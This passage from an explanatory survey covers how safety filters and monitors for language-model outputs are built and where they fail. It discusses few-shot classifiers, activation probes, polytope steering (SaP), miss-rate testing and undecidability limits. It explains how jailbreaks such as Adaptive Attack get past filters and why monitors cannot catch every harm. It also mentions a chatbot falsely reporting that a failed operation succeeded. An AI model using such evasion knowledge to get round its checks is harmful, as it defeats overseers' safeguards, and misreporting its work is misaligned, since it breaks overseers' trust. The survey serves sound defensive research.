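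They tested this with PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, on grading how good or bad an action is and on detecting toxic comments on Wikipedia. Each task had five rules, and they treated each rule in turn as the new one. The table shows averages over the five rules. F1 combines the share of correct answers among those the classifier gives with the share of true cases it finds, and 100 is perfect. As before, an AUC of 0.5 is chance.

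| Examples used for the new rule | Moral judgement, F1 | Toxicity, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 0.73 |
| Five | 23.4 | 0.77 |
| Five, plus 100 random old examples | 24.2 | – |
| Five, plus the 100 most similar old examples | 37.4 | 0.89 |

According to the paper's text, no method improved on the original classifier with five examples alone, but its toxicity results show a small gain. The choice of examples mattered a great deal. For one moral rule, the classifier scored 31.0 without new examples and 9.0 after training on five that closely resembled the old rules. Adding similar old examples raised the score to 32.7.

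The method worked even when the new rule was largely unrelated to the old ones. Threats rarely coincided with other kinds of toxic comment, yet the AUC for threats rose from 0.71 to 0.89. On moral judgement, a classifier trained on many examples of all five rules scored 53.2, and using five examples and those most closely related to them closed only about half the gap to that score. The method also started from a classifier already trained on 15,000 labelled examples for each of the other four rules.

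### Policies and cases supplied at run time

By 2025, developers could give a classifier a new policy without retraining it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that receive a written policy together with each text, which can be a user's message, a model's output or a whole conversation. A conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. OpenAI trained its system by rewarding it for reaching the same judgements as human experts, so that it would learn to apply policies in general. *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes the same change for hate speech, from deciding whether a text is hate speech to deciding whether it violates the hate speech policy.

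These models are useful but far from exact. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model labelled 46.3 per cent of texts correctly under all the policies, and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. This test is strict, since with ten policies and independent errors, for example, a model that judged each policy correctly 93 per cent of the time would score about the same. On an older public moderation dataset, both models had an F1 of 82.9. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that reasoning about every text takes a lot of computation. For some subjects it therefore uses small, fast classifiers to decide which texts need further checking.

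*DynaGuard* (2025) introduced another model of this kind, which checks text against rules written by users. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that DynaGuard's 8-billion-parameter version was 80.1 per cent accurate on a benchmark of such rules but missed 31 per cent of violations. Its reported scores imply that it also flagged about 9 per cent of the texts that broke no rule. AdaGuard's own model missed 25 per cent of violations but was less accurate overall, so it must have wrongly flagged more texts.

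A developer can also change a filter's behaviour by editing the examples it retrieves. *Class-RAG* (2024) retrieves the stored safe and unsafe examples most similar to a new text and passes them to a fine-tuned classifier. New examples take effect within minutes to hours. In *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used retrieved examples to start enforcing rules against new kinds of violation within days. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025) describes a retrieval system at TikTok that serves as a quick fix for new harmful trends.

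*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels posts by a vote among stored examples. The system, built for the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, extracts the main claim and the most suspicious phrases from a post and computes an embedding from them. It then finds the 16 nearest stored examples, and each one that is close enough counts as a vote for its own label. If none is close enough, a person decides. The researchers tested the system on posts about conflict between men and women, with four levels of risk, before and after a policy change that altered a fifth of the labels. In the table, average recall is the share of posts at each level that a method labelled correctly, averaged over the four levels.

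| Method | Average recall, old policy | Average recall, new policy | Safe posts not labelled safe, old policy | Safe posts not labelled safe, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8% | 46.1% | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 76.6% | 65.6% | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| Class-RAG | 78.6% | 66.1% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| CaseLaw | 83.9% | 82.8% | 11.7% | 12.0% |

CaseLaw adapted to a policy change without retraining, but it needed far more than a few labels. It stored 40,000 labelled posts, and about 8,000 would have needed new labels if the change affected all parts of the dataset equally. The model that extracts claims and phrases had been trained on another 100,000 annotated posts.

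Results are weaker when the store of examples is very small. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested a filter that compares each prompt with 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples. It uses both embeddings and a language model's internal activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes the text. On short prompts about harmful subjects, its AUC was 0.81 with one model and 0.75 with another. On prompts longer than 1,000 tokens, the average AUC for activations alone fell from 0.74 to 0.55, because the stored examples were all short and length changes the activations. Adding a second store of longer examples and scoring each prompt in several places raised that average to 0.83.

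Training on a large synthetic dataset remains a strong alternative. *Fence* (2026) trained small models on synthetic examples for two tasks at a financial company, detecting off-topic requests and detecting attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The small models were more accurate than prompted large language models and cheaper to run.

### Concepts the model already has

Five examples can be enough to pick out a concept that a language model already represents, such as a scam, though they are too few to learn the concept from scratch. Suppose the model has 1,000 concepts that might define the new harm, and each wrong concept has an independent one-half chance of fitting any given unsafe example. Five unsafe examples then leave about 31 wrong concepts, and ten leave about one. Ruling out a concept that is too broad, such as "asks for money", takes a harmless example that fits it,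 such as a genuine charity appeal.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) argues that fine-tuning a general language model into a safety classifier changes how the model decides more than what it represents, so its activations may still contain features that its verdict ignores. To use these features, Sandoval and Topcu train probes, which compute a weighted sum of the activations. A probe estimates whether the classifier's verdict on a prompt and its answer conflicts with the developer's policy, and reverses the verdict if it probably does. GPT-5-Nano produced the training labels by applying the written policy.

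In tests of three classifiers on two datasets, the probes caught between 29 and 81 per cent of the unsafe items that the classifiers had passed. For Llama Guard 3 on one dataset, the probes caught 70 per cent of these misses, while over-blocks rose from 4.9 to 8.0 per cent. For WildGuard, they caught 38 per cent, and over-blocks fell from 12.0 to 6.7 per cent. Probes given only which words and phrases occurred in the text caught fewer misses in every comparison, so the activations must have contained information beyond this.

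The probes' failures are better evidence for the argument. The researchers simulated 100 cases in which a new category of harm appeared. In 79 of them, retraining the probes restored the filter to its earlier standard within a limited budget, typically with about 600 labels. In 13 cases, using every label available in the dataset did not restore it. In one of these, which involved disinformation, retraining on 3,720 labels did not increase the share of unsafe items caught. Fine-tuning the classifier itself on 480 labelled items then raised that share by about six percentage points. We would expect this if a probe can only select among existing features, while fine-tuning can also create new ones.

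By the same reasoning, a few examples may select a concept that has nothing to do with harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful prompts from ordinary ones. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new prompts from their training datasets, but they caught at most 31 per cent of the harmful prompts in another well-known benchmark, and in one case none. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well on the training datasets.

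To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful part of each prompt and kept its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63 and 92 per cent of these harmless prompts. When the researchers rephrased the same prompts in a different style, the probes did not flag most of them. The probes also flagged 40 to 80 per cent of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

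These results are compatible with those of Sandoval and Topcu. Wang and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from different datasets, so style alone was enough to separate them. Sandoval and Topcu took their safe and unsafe items from the same datasets, so style was less useful for telling them apart. A developer who wants to block the scam messages should therefore include harmless examples that closely resemble them, such as real requests for help between relatives. Rapid Response may have the weakness that Wang and colleagues found, since it trained its filters to separate attacks from ordinary chats.

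### Why nothing bounds the misses

These filters depend on far more data than the few labelled examples of the new harm. Fine-tuning in Rapid Response needed only one observed attack per type, but it also used thousands of generated variants, thousands of harmless prompts, a classifier already trained on harmful content and a large model that could imitate an attack. Balashankar and colleagues used their five examples in addition to 60,000 labels for other moral rules.

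The bound for finite classes doesn't apply to such filters, because it requires a list of candidates fixed in advance and examples drawn at random from the outputs the filter will screen. Nobody can list all the concepts in a language model. A thousand variants of one attack are not a random sample of future attacks, because they all reflect one model's interpretation of that attack. No theorem guarantees that two texts with the same harmful meaning have similar embeddings.

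A developer can still test the finished filter. Over-blocks are easy to measure because harmless outputs are plentiful, but misses are much harder to measure. If a filter catches all of five fresh unsafe examples, we can be 95 per cent confident only that it misses less than 45 per cent of such outputs. Lowering that limit to 10 per cent takes about 30 fresh examples, if it catches all of them. A developer who knows of only five cases could generate more, but the test would then measure how well the filter catches the generating model's text, which may differ from what real users write.

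## Learning a region of safe text in embedding space

If a filter judges outputs by their embeddings, each output is a point in space and the safe set is a region. Suppose this region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two safe points is also safe. The smallest region that fits a set of safe examples is then their convex hull. A filter that passes only points inside the hull has no misses because the hull, like any smallest fit, lies entirely within the true safe region.

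With many dimensions, though, the hull blocks almost everything. Activations in Llama 2 7B, an older Meta model, consist of 4,096 numbers. Just as three points in ordinary space span only a flat triangle, 4,096 examples span only a flat shape in this space, and a new output will almost never fall exactly on it. Adding more examples soon makes the hull impossible to compute. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) note that the running time of a standard algorithm grows as the number of examples raised to the power of 2,048, half the number of dimensions. They therefore learn the region from both safe and unsafe examples, which makes the problem manageable but gives up the guarantee against misses.

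### A polytope with learned faces

Their system, SaP, represents the safe set as a polytope, a region bounded by flat faces. It takes the activations from one layer of a language model and converts them into a list f of 16,384 numbers, called features. Each face k has a list of weights φₖ and a threshold ξₖ, and requires that

φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ,

where the left side multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. An output is unsafe if it violates at least one of these inequalities.

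Suppose one feature measures how violent a text is and another measures how much it reads like instructions, both from 0 to 1. A face with a weight of 1 on each feature and a threshold of 1.2 allows a war report (0.9 and 0.1) and a recipe (0 and 0.9), but blocks instructions for an attack (0.9 and 0.9).

A banned string is a simple face whose only feature is the number of times the string occurs, with a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0. A list of banned strings is therefore a polytope, and Polygraph's Bayes signature, which added up token scores, was a single face. A developer can read a banned string and see exactly what it blocks, while a learned face is a list of 16,384 weights on unnamed features. A learned face is also harder to determine from examples, because infinitely many faces can cut off one unsafe point, while one unsafe output leaves a limited number of candidates for a banned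 string. However, a learned face may catch a paraphrase that shares no distinctive words with earlier examples. Unlike a banned string, it may also stop flagging an output as the model writes more, because later text can move the activations back across the face.

To learn the faces, SaP adjusts the weights and thresholds step by step to reduce a total penalty. With [x]₊ standing for x if x is positive and 0 otherwise, the main penalties are

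safe example: the sum over all faces k of [κ + φₖ · f − ξₖ]₊

unsafe example: [κ − φ_z · f + ξ_z]₊ for one assigned face z.

A safe example therefore has to lie inside every face by a margin κ, but an unsafe one only has to lie outside one face. SaP normally assigns each unsafe example to the face it violates most, but reassigns some at random so that a few faces don't end up with all of them. Further penalties keep the weights small and most features near zero.

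Although the only labels were "safe" and "unsafe", some faces specialised. One responded mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying, while others responded to a mixture of bombs, gangs and killing. Many faces rarely responded to anything in the training data.

When the activations fall outside the polytope, SaP steers the model by searching for the nearest activations inside the polytope and continuing generation from there. In practice, SaP takes 100 small steps that balance staying close to the original activations against reducing constraint violations, so the final activations may still be outside the polytope.

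Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine methods of getting a model to answer harmful requests. For each model, they trained SaP on 80 per cent of the attack prompts from the three most effective methods, leaving out one called Adaptive Attack. They treated every token of a response as a separate example with the label of the whole response. They also used the polytope as an ordinary filter, which replaced the next token with "Sorry" as soon as it detected a violation. The exam in the table is MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects.

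| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, steering | Exam score, no defence | Exam score, steering | Exam score, blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 45.8% | 45.7% | 44.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 63.4% | 63.3% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | 52.7% | 52.7% | 51.2% |

Steering barely lowered Ministral's exam score, but blocking brought it close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The polytope must have rejected a great many harmless answers, which had little effect on the score under steering because it changed the activations only slightly. Labelling every token of a harmful response as unsafe may have contributed to these wrong rejections, since such responses also contain ordinary words. With steering, however, Ministral often wrote incoherent text under attack.

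As an output filter, a polytope with flat faces was no more accurate than an ordinary neural network of similar size. On BeaverTails, a collection of 330,000 labelled sentences about 14 kinds of harm, a polytope using Llama 2's activations was 82.2 per cent accurate, and the neural network was 83.9 per cent accurate. A single face reached 81.2 per cent.

These experiments used far more than a few labels, and the available theoretical guarantee requires even more. Chen and colleagues quote a bound on the number of labelled examples needed to learn a polytope, assuming that some polytope separates safe from unsafe text with a margin. For 10 per cent error and 95 per cent confidence, the bound exceeds 23 million examples even for the least flexible class it covers. This is only an upper limit on the number needed, but the accuracy on BeaverTails gives little reason to think that the assumption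 holds.

### Unsafe text as an outlier

A filter can also learn from safe text alone without fitting the smallest region. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) presents T3, which flags any text that lies in an unusual position relative to about 40,000 safe examples. T3 embeds each text with three different models. For each embedding, it measures whether the text falls among the safe examples, how densely they surround it, and how many of them are closer to it than its neighbours among the other texts under test. It then estimates which combinations of these measurements are normal for safe text and flags any text with a different combination. It can check a model's output every 20 tokens, which added about 6 per cent to the running time on a large workload.

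The table shows how much safe text each filter flagged when its threshold was set to catch 95 per cent of the harmful text. PolyGuard is a classifier trained to recognise harm.

| Harmful test set | False alarms, T3 | False alarms, PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language (OffensEval) | 2.0% | 53.2% |
| Toxic text (RealToxicityPrompts) | 16.7% | 53.8% |
| Direct harmful requests (AdvBench) | 17.3% | 66.5% |
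| Jailbreaks (JailbreakBench) | 45.4% | 72.0% |
| Varied harms (BeaverTails) | 87.6% | 72.7% |

These figures probably overstate T3's performance. The safe test examples came from the same sources as its training data, and the harmful ones came from other datasets, so T3 could succeed by recognising the source. In the test on harmful text about human resources, its false alarm rate was only 0.4 per cent, but the safe texts were general requests, so the result doesn't show that T3 would accept a harmless question about human resources.

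T3's score for a text also depends on the other texts tested with it. When the measurements that use those other texts were removed, the false alarm rate on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6 per cent to 21–35 per cent. A harmful text from a benchmark is tested alongside many similar texts, but a single harmful output among ordinary ones would not be, so T3 might score it quite differently.

Even after training on 3,500 harmless prompts that sound alarming, two versions of T3 flagged 22 and 25 per cent of new ones, again at the threshold that caught 95 per cent of toxic prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 15 per cent. Neither T3 nor any other method did much better than chance on a dataset of paired chatbot answers in which the better and worse answer often differed by only a few words.

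An unfamiliar language can cause far more false alarms. When Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) translated harmless conversations into Swahili for *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, an outlier detector flagged 98.4 per cent of them. Adding just 20 Swahili examples to its training data cut this to 7.6 per cent. A few labels can fix such a gap, but the developer has to notice it first. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 detects harmful prompts about equally well in more than 14 languages, but a filter that flagged everything in an unfamiliar language could also catch the harmful prompts equally well.

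Feng and colleagues also measured whether outlier detection finds kinds of failure that nobody had labelled, such as a chatbot pretending that a failed operation had succeeded. A classifier trained without examples of seven such kinds caught 39 per cent of those failures on average. Adding two outlier detectors raised this to 45 per cent, a larger gain than they got from using a classifier 20 times the size.

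High dimension may be less of an obstacle than the convex hull suggests. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, convert activations into thousands of features, of which only about a hundred are active for a typical text. Similar texts mostly activate the same ones. One version of their filter groups safe texts into clusters, keeps the most commonly active features, and measures how far a new text is from the centre of the nearest cluster. They prove that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of features active within a neighbourhood, but only logarithmically with the total number of features. On six models, this version's AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.94, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a simple classifier also trained on labelled unsafe text.

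### Why simple shapes can be unlearnable

PAC theory explains why no such filter can work for every source of outputs. Suppose an embedding has only two dimensions and a straight line separates safe from unsafe outputs. A million possible outputs lie on a circle, and the learner gets 1,000 safe examples.

If all million outputs are safe and equally common, the learner has seen at most 1,000 of them and must pass most of the others to keep its error low. Suppose instead that the line cuts off only one output, which is unsafe and makes up half of everything the model writes. The safe examples look the same as in the first case because they never include the unsafe output, so for most choices of that output, the learner will pass it and be wrong half the time. The convex hull would block the unsafe output, but in the first case it would block at least 99.9 per cent of safe outputs.

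Natarajan began the study of PAC learning from positive examples in 1987. He required the learner to return a member of the class and never to accept anything outside the target, so a filter trained only on safe examples would never miss unsafe text. He showed that this is possible only if the smallest fit always belongs to the class and the class has finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that members of the class can divide into safe and unsafe in every possible way. It is three for regions on one side of a straight line.

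Natarajan conjectured that allowing a few misses would make no difference. Ben-David and colleagues disprove this with a class that contains {1}, {2} and every set {1, 2, i} for i ≥ 3. If the learner sees many examples, all of them 1 or 2, the smallest set that fits is {1, 2}, which isn't in the class. The learner can instead return {1, 2, i} with i drawn at random from a long list, so it is unlikely to pass any particular unsafe output.

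Even if a developer can use a filter from outside the class, straight-line filters can't be learned from positive examples alone. Without Natarajan's restrictions, a class is learnable from positive examples if and only if the intersections of its members have finite VC dimension. Regions bounded by a straight line can intersect to form polygons with any number of corners. These polygons can pick out any subset of any number of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) calls the overall picture largely negative.

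### A condition that restores learning

The circle example depends on an extreme source, in which one output that the safe examples never reveal makes up half of the total. Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, rule this out by giving the learner a second, unlabelled sample from a reference source D. Let D* be the source that the filter will judge. They assume that for every set S of outputs,

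D*(S) ≤ D(S)^(1/q) / σ,

where D(S) and D*(S) are the probabilities of S under each source, and σ (at most 1) and q (at least 1) are known constants. If q is 1 and σ is one half, nothing can be more than twice as common in D* as in D. If D gives all million outputs on the circle equal probability, the unsafe one can then make up at most two millionths of D*.

Under this condition, every class with finite VC dimension V is learnable from safe examples and unlabelled ones. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the learner needs

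(V + ln(1/δ)) / (εσ)^(2q)

examples of each kind. The unlabelled sample shows the learner how much other text a candidate region would let in. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026), in *PAC Learning to Sample*, describe a simpler rule for cases where the learner knows the whole distribution, which is to choose the smallest region in the class that contains all the examples.

Ordinary text plausibly meets the condition if D is a recent log of the same model's outputs to the same kinds of users. If nothing has changed, D and D* are identical and both constants are 1. A gradual shift in topics would only lower σ. But the condition fails if a new model or a new jailbreak produces text that could never have appeared in the log, because D(S) is then zero but D*(S) is positive.

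Even when the condition holds, the formula gives large sample sizes. A single face over 16,384 features has a VC dimension of 16,385. With ε = 0.1, σ = 0.5 and q = 1, that means about 6.6 million safe examples, before counting the factors the formula omits. A filter with a low overall error could also miss many of the unsafe outputs, since they are rare.

### Testing for a miss rate

However a developer has learned a filter, they can still measure its error rate on outputs from a stated source. Suppose the filter misses a share p of unsafe outputs. It will catch all of n independent unsafe outputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 0.1 per cent, the developer needs 0.999ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which gives

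n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

So the filter has to catch all of about 3,000 fresh unsafe outputs. If it misses one, the developer needs about 4,740 outputs in total to make the same claim. A developer who tests 20 filters on the same outputs and keeps one that caught them all needs about 6,000, because one of the 20 might have done so by chance.

If one output in 1,000 is unsafe, finding 3,000 unsafe outputs by random sampling means labelling about three million outputs. Generated variants of known unsafe outputs can't replace this sample, because the variants aren't independent draws from the same source.

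The claim applies only to the source that supplied the test. If 1 per cent of unsafe outputs later belong to a new kind that the filter never catches, its miss rate is at least 1 per cent, ten times the certified limit of 0.1 per cent. Lee and colleagues' condition, applied to unsafe outputs, also limits the effect of a milder shift. If no unsafe output becomes more than twice as common, a miss rate below 0.1 per cent stays below 0.2 per cent. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) describes a detector based on activations that did poorly on datasets from other sources, and suggests adding a few harmful examples from the new source, such as 50. This might repair the filter, but certifying it again would require another 3,000 examples.

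An adversary looks for outputs that the filter misses rather than drawing them at random. With a miss rate of 0.1 per cent, someone who can make 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one unsafe output past the filter, and can then reuse whatever worked. SaP's results on Qwen2 show that a low average success rate can hide an attack that works reliably. Steering cut the average success rate of eight of the nine attack methods to 0.8 per cent. Adaptive Attack, the method left out of training, succeeded every time against steering, and 90 per cent of the time when the polytope was used to block outputs instead.

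## Policies about truth and effect

More labelled examples usually make a filter more accurate, but for some policies every filter makes mistakes, even if its developer knows exactly what the policy forbids. Amer and colleagues prove that if a model can write every possible string, an exact filter, which blocks every forbidden output and nothing else, exists if and only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly determines whether the policy forbids a given string.

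An algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the filter. Conversely, an exact filter is itself an algorithm that decides the policy. Given any string, it always returns an answer, and the answer is correct because the model could have produced that string. If the filter also needs the user's prompt, the algorithm must first find a prompt for which the model could output the string. It can try every combination of prompt and random choices in turn, and the search always ends because the model can output every string.

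If the policy is undecidable, every filter is wrong about infinitely many strings, because a developer could make a filter with finitely many errors exact by adding a list of corrections. A filter that never misses an unsafe string must therefore block infinitely many safe ones, and a filter that never blocks a safe string must miss infinitely many unsafe ones. This also applies when the filter is a language model, since a language model is an algorithm. For any filter that makes random choices, there is some output it gets wrong at least half the time. Even for a policy that only bans one word, no algorithm can determine from the code of an arbitrary filter whether it ever misses an unsafe string.

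### From banned phrases to harmful instructions

A ban on phrases is decidable, and a finite automaton that searches for them is an exact filter. An automaton can also account for some context, for example by banning a word unless a particular second word follows it. Some policies are decidable even though no finite automaton can enforce them, such as a requirement that all brackets match, however deeply they are nested.

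Enforcing policies about truth and effect can require solving the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. If one could, a program could run the algorithm on its own code and then do the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. A policy is undecidable if every question about whether a program halts can be turned into a question about whether some output is unsafe.

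No algorithm can exactly enforce a policy that forbids every false sentence of arithmetic and no true one. We can code each step of a program as a number and so write "this program never finishes" as a sentence about whole numbers. An exact filter would pass the sentence if it is true and block it if it is false, which would solve the halting problem. Amer and colleagues use Gödel's incompleteness theorem to prove the stronger result that no algorithm can list all the true sentences and no false ones, so a model that writes only true sentences of arithmetic will leave out infinitely many of them. These results need both addition and multiplication, because truth is decidable in arithmetic with addition alone.

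They also have little to do with everyday falsehoods. Whether Brian Hood went to prison is a matter of record, but a filter would need access to that record, not just the text of the accusation, to check it.

Suppose a policy forbids programs that delete a user's files. Given any program P, we can write a second program that runs P with no outside effects and deletes the files if P halts. The second program is unsafe exactly when P halts, so an exact filter would again solve the halting problem. A similar construction works for every policy that judges programs only by the actions they perform, unless the policy forbids all programs or none. This is a version of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953.

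Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still unresolved when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. There is no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so running the program for any practical length of time would not show whether it is safe.

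A developer can confirm that a program performs a forbidden action by running it until it does, but no general method can confirm that every safe program is safe. For two other policies that Pérez-Acle considers, no general method can confirm either that a program violates the policy or that it complies.

| Policy for programs | Can an algorithm confirm every violation? | Can an algorithm confirm every safe program? |
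|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same text whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program has published less with one secret than with the other, it may be leaking information or just running more slowly. Its behaviour so far also can't show whether it will answer every request, because it may still answer a pending request or fail to answer the next one.

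The last policy in Amer and colleagues' sequence forbids messages that lead the reader to do something harmful. Their proof assumes a reader who follows any instructions exactly, with unlimited time and memory. A message that tells this reader to run a program leads to harm if and only if the program would, so the policy is undecidable for the same reason as before. No person reads like this, and Amer and colleagues say their result is not a theorem about persuasion. Whether a scam message will persuade someone to send money is hard to predict for other reasons, including that it depends on what the person already knows about the sender.

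### Limits on length and time

Real models have a maximum output length, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. If outputs can have at most n characters, only finitely many are unsafe, and a list of those is an exact filter. But if the full policy is undecidable, no algorithm can produce the right list for every n, because we could use that algorithm to decide whether any string is unsafe by producing the list for its length and looking it up. The proof that a list exists therefore doesn't help a developer write it.

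A limit on running time also makes policies about programs decidable, since a developer can run each program in isolation for the full time allowed. Pérez-Acle proves that any method that is always much faster than this must sometimes give a wrong answer or no answer. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so a checker that answers well before the time limit will be wrong about that program.

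Engineers often accept over-blocks instead. For example, the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside an operating system's kernel, rejects any program it can't prove safe, including some harmless ones.

### Stopping actions instead of judging text

A monitor that watches a program run can enforce some policies that no text filter can. If the policy forbids deleting files, the monitor lets the program run and stops it just before it deletes one, so it never has to predict whether the program will delete anything. This enforcement is exact, because it prevents every deletion and never stops a program that deletes nothing.

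A monitor can enforce some policies that analysis in advance cannot, even though it has less information. As Schneider points out, it has no information about a program's later steps or the other ways the program might have run, whereas a tool that analyses the code in advance can try to reason about every possible run. But that tool must give its result before the program runs, and Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider showed in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006) that it can enforce only decidable properties of programs. A monitor needs only an algorithm that decides whether the actions so far, together with the next one, break the policy. Ray arrives at essentially the same condition for gates that approve or reject an AI agent's actions, and shows that letting the gate make random choices does not allow it to enforce any other kind of policy.

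The monitor has to observe every action and be able to stop it, and the developer has to be able to list the harmful actions. Many harms can't be captured by such a list. A monitor can detect that an agent is about to send an email, but to determine whether the email contains a false accusation, it has to classify the text just as an output filter would. Amer and colleagues prove that if a policy on texts is undecidable, no monitor can exactly enforce a ban on delivering the texts it forbids. If the harm would come from a later action by the recipient, another monitor may be able to stop that action.

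Blocking some of an agent's actions need not make it less useful. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes short Python checks on the details of an agent's requests and the state of the database it is changing. On a benchmark, these checks made the agent safer and helped it complete more tasks, because the actions they blocked would have corrupted the data without any visible error.

### Harm that depends on the reader

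So far the unsafe set has been a fixed set of strings. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, consider policies under which the same text can be harmless to one reader and harmful to another who knows how to interpret it. They prove that if a filter has to allow for every interpretation a reader might know, it must either pass everything or block everything, even when outputs have a maximum length. This result doesn't contradict the existence of an exact list for such outputs, because here the right list depends on the reader.

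The assumption is strong, because no real reader knows every possible interpretation, and a filter that sees the whole conversation may be able to tell which one is intended. But even if safety depends less on the reader, an output that reviewers label safe with one reader in mind may be unsafe for another. The labelled outputs may then not define a single unsafe set to learn.

Answers that are each safe alone can also be harmful in combination. A filter that judges one output at a time cannot detect this, even if it judges each one correctly. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating this as a computer security problem, by controlling who can use a model and monitoring what users do. A developer could also restrict the model to a list of approved outputs, but this would make it much less useful.

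Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, consider filters that must run in a reasonable time. Under a cryptographic assumption, they prove that for every language model there is another, about as fast, whose outputs are harmful under some definition of harm, but no efficient filter can tell the two models' outputs apart. This holds even for filters that run for longer than the model. An exact filter can exist in this setting, but it would be far too slow to use. Labelled examples don't help, because the result covers every efficient filter, however a developer obtained it.

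Ball and colleagues constructed both the second model and the definition of harm for the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that harmful outputs from real models are this hard to recognise. They conclude that filters outside a model can't guarantee safety, and that developers need access to its internal workings. The theorem supports this as a claim about models in general, but such a filter may still work well for a particular model and policy.

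### Existence, speed and examples

A policy may have an exact filter that runs too slowly, or one that runs fast enough but cannot be found from a few examples.

Suppose a policy forbids false statements about whether each of 1,000 named people has a criminal conviction. A table with 1,000 entries is an exact filter, and looking up a name in it takes almost no time. But if the convictions follow no pattern, labelled statements about 20 of these people give no information about the other 980. If each person is equally likely to have a conviction or not, any learner will be wrong about 49 per cent of the 1,000 on average. Reducing this to 10 per cent requires labels for 800 people. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a general result of this kind about models that answer questions. In the worst case, and without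 any assumption about which answers are correct, no learner needs much less data than one that memorises its examples.

A policy can be easy to learn even when no exact filter for it exists. Suppose the policy forbids programs that perform one particular action, and the learner knows that the action is one of 100. A single unsafe program that performs only that action and then stops identifies the policy. But the learner still can't build an exact filter, because no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever perform the action.

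| Policy | Does an exact filter exist? | Can it always be fast? | Can a few examples identify the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No output may contain one banned string | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No false statements about 1,000 people's convictions | Yes | Yes | No |
| No program may perform one of 100 actions within a time limit | Yes | No, it may take about as long as running the program | Yes |
| No program may ever perform one of 100 actions | No | – | Yes |

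Even when a few examples contain enough information, computing a filter from them may be intractable, as it is for banned subsequences in the worst case.

### Low error in ordinary use

One reply to these theorems is that a useful filter needs only a low error rate on the outputs a model normally writes. Even infinitely many errors can have a very low combined probability. If the first string on an endless list has probability 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on, all the strings after the twentieth have a combined probability of less than one in a million. Suzuki and colleagues use this argument against the claim that language models must hallucinate often because they hallucinate on infinitely many inputs. They show that enough correct training data can make the probability of a hallucination as small as desired.

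Amer and colleagues agree that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. For any policy and any source of outputs, some finite set of strings accounts for 99.9 per cent of what the source produces. A filter that passes the safe strings in this set and blocks everything else never passes an unsafe string, and it over-blocks less than 0.1 per cent of the time. Like the list for outputs of limited length, this filter is hard to find, because someone would have to label every string in the set.

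Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest that checkers can be much more accurate on ordinary programs than in the worst case. Of 2.2 million random programs, 1.6 per cent performed a forbidden action. A check that ran each program for only eight steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest tested. A check that ran for 128 steps missed no unsafe programs of any length. Pérez-Acle also tested eight checkers on programs designed to contradict them. The checker that ran each program for the full time allowed was always right, and the other seven were always wrong.

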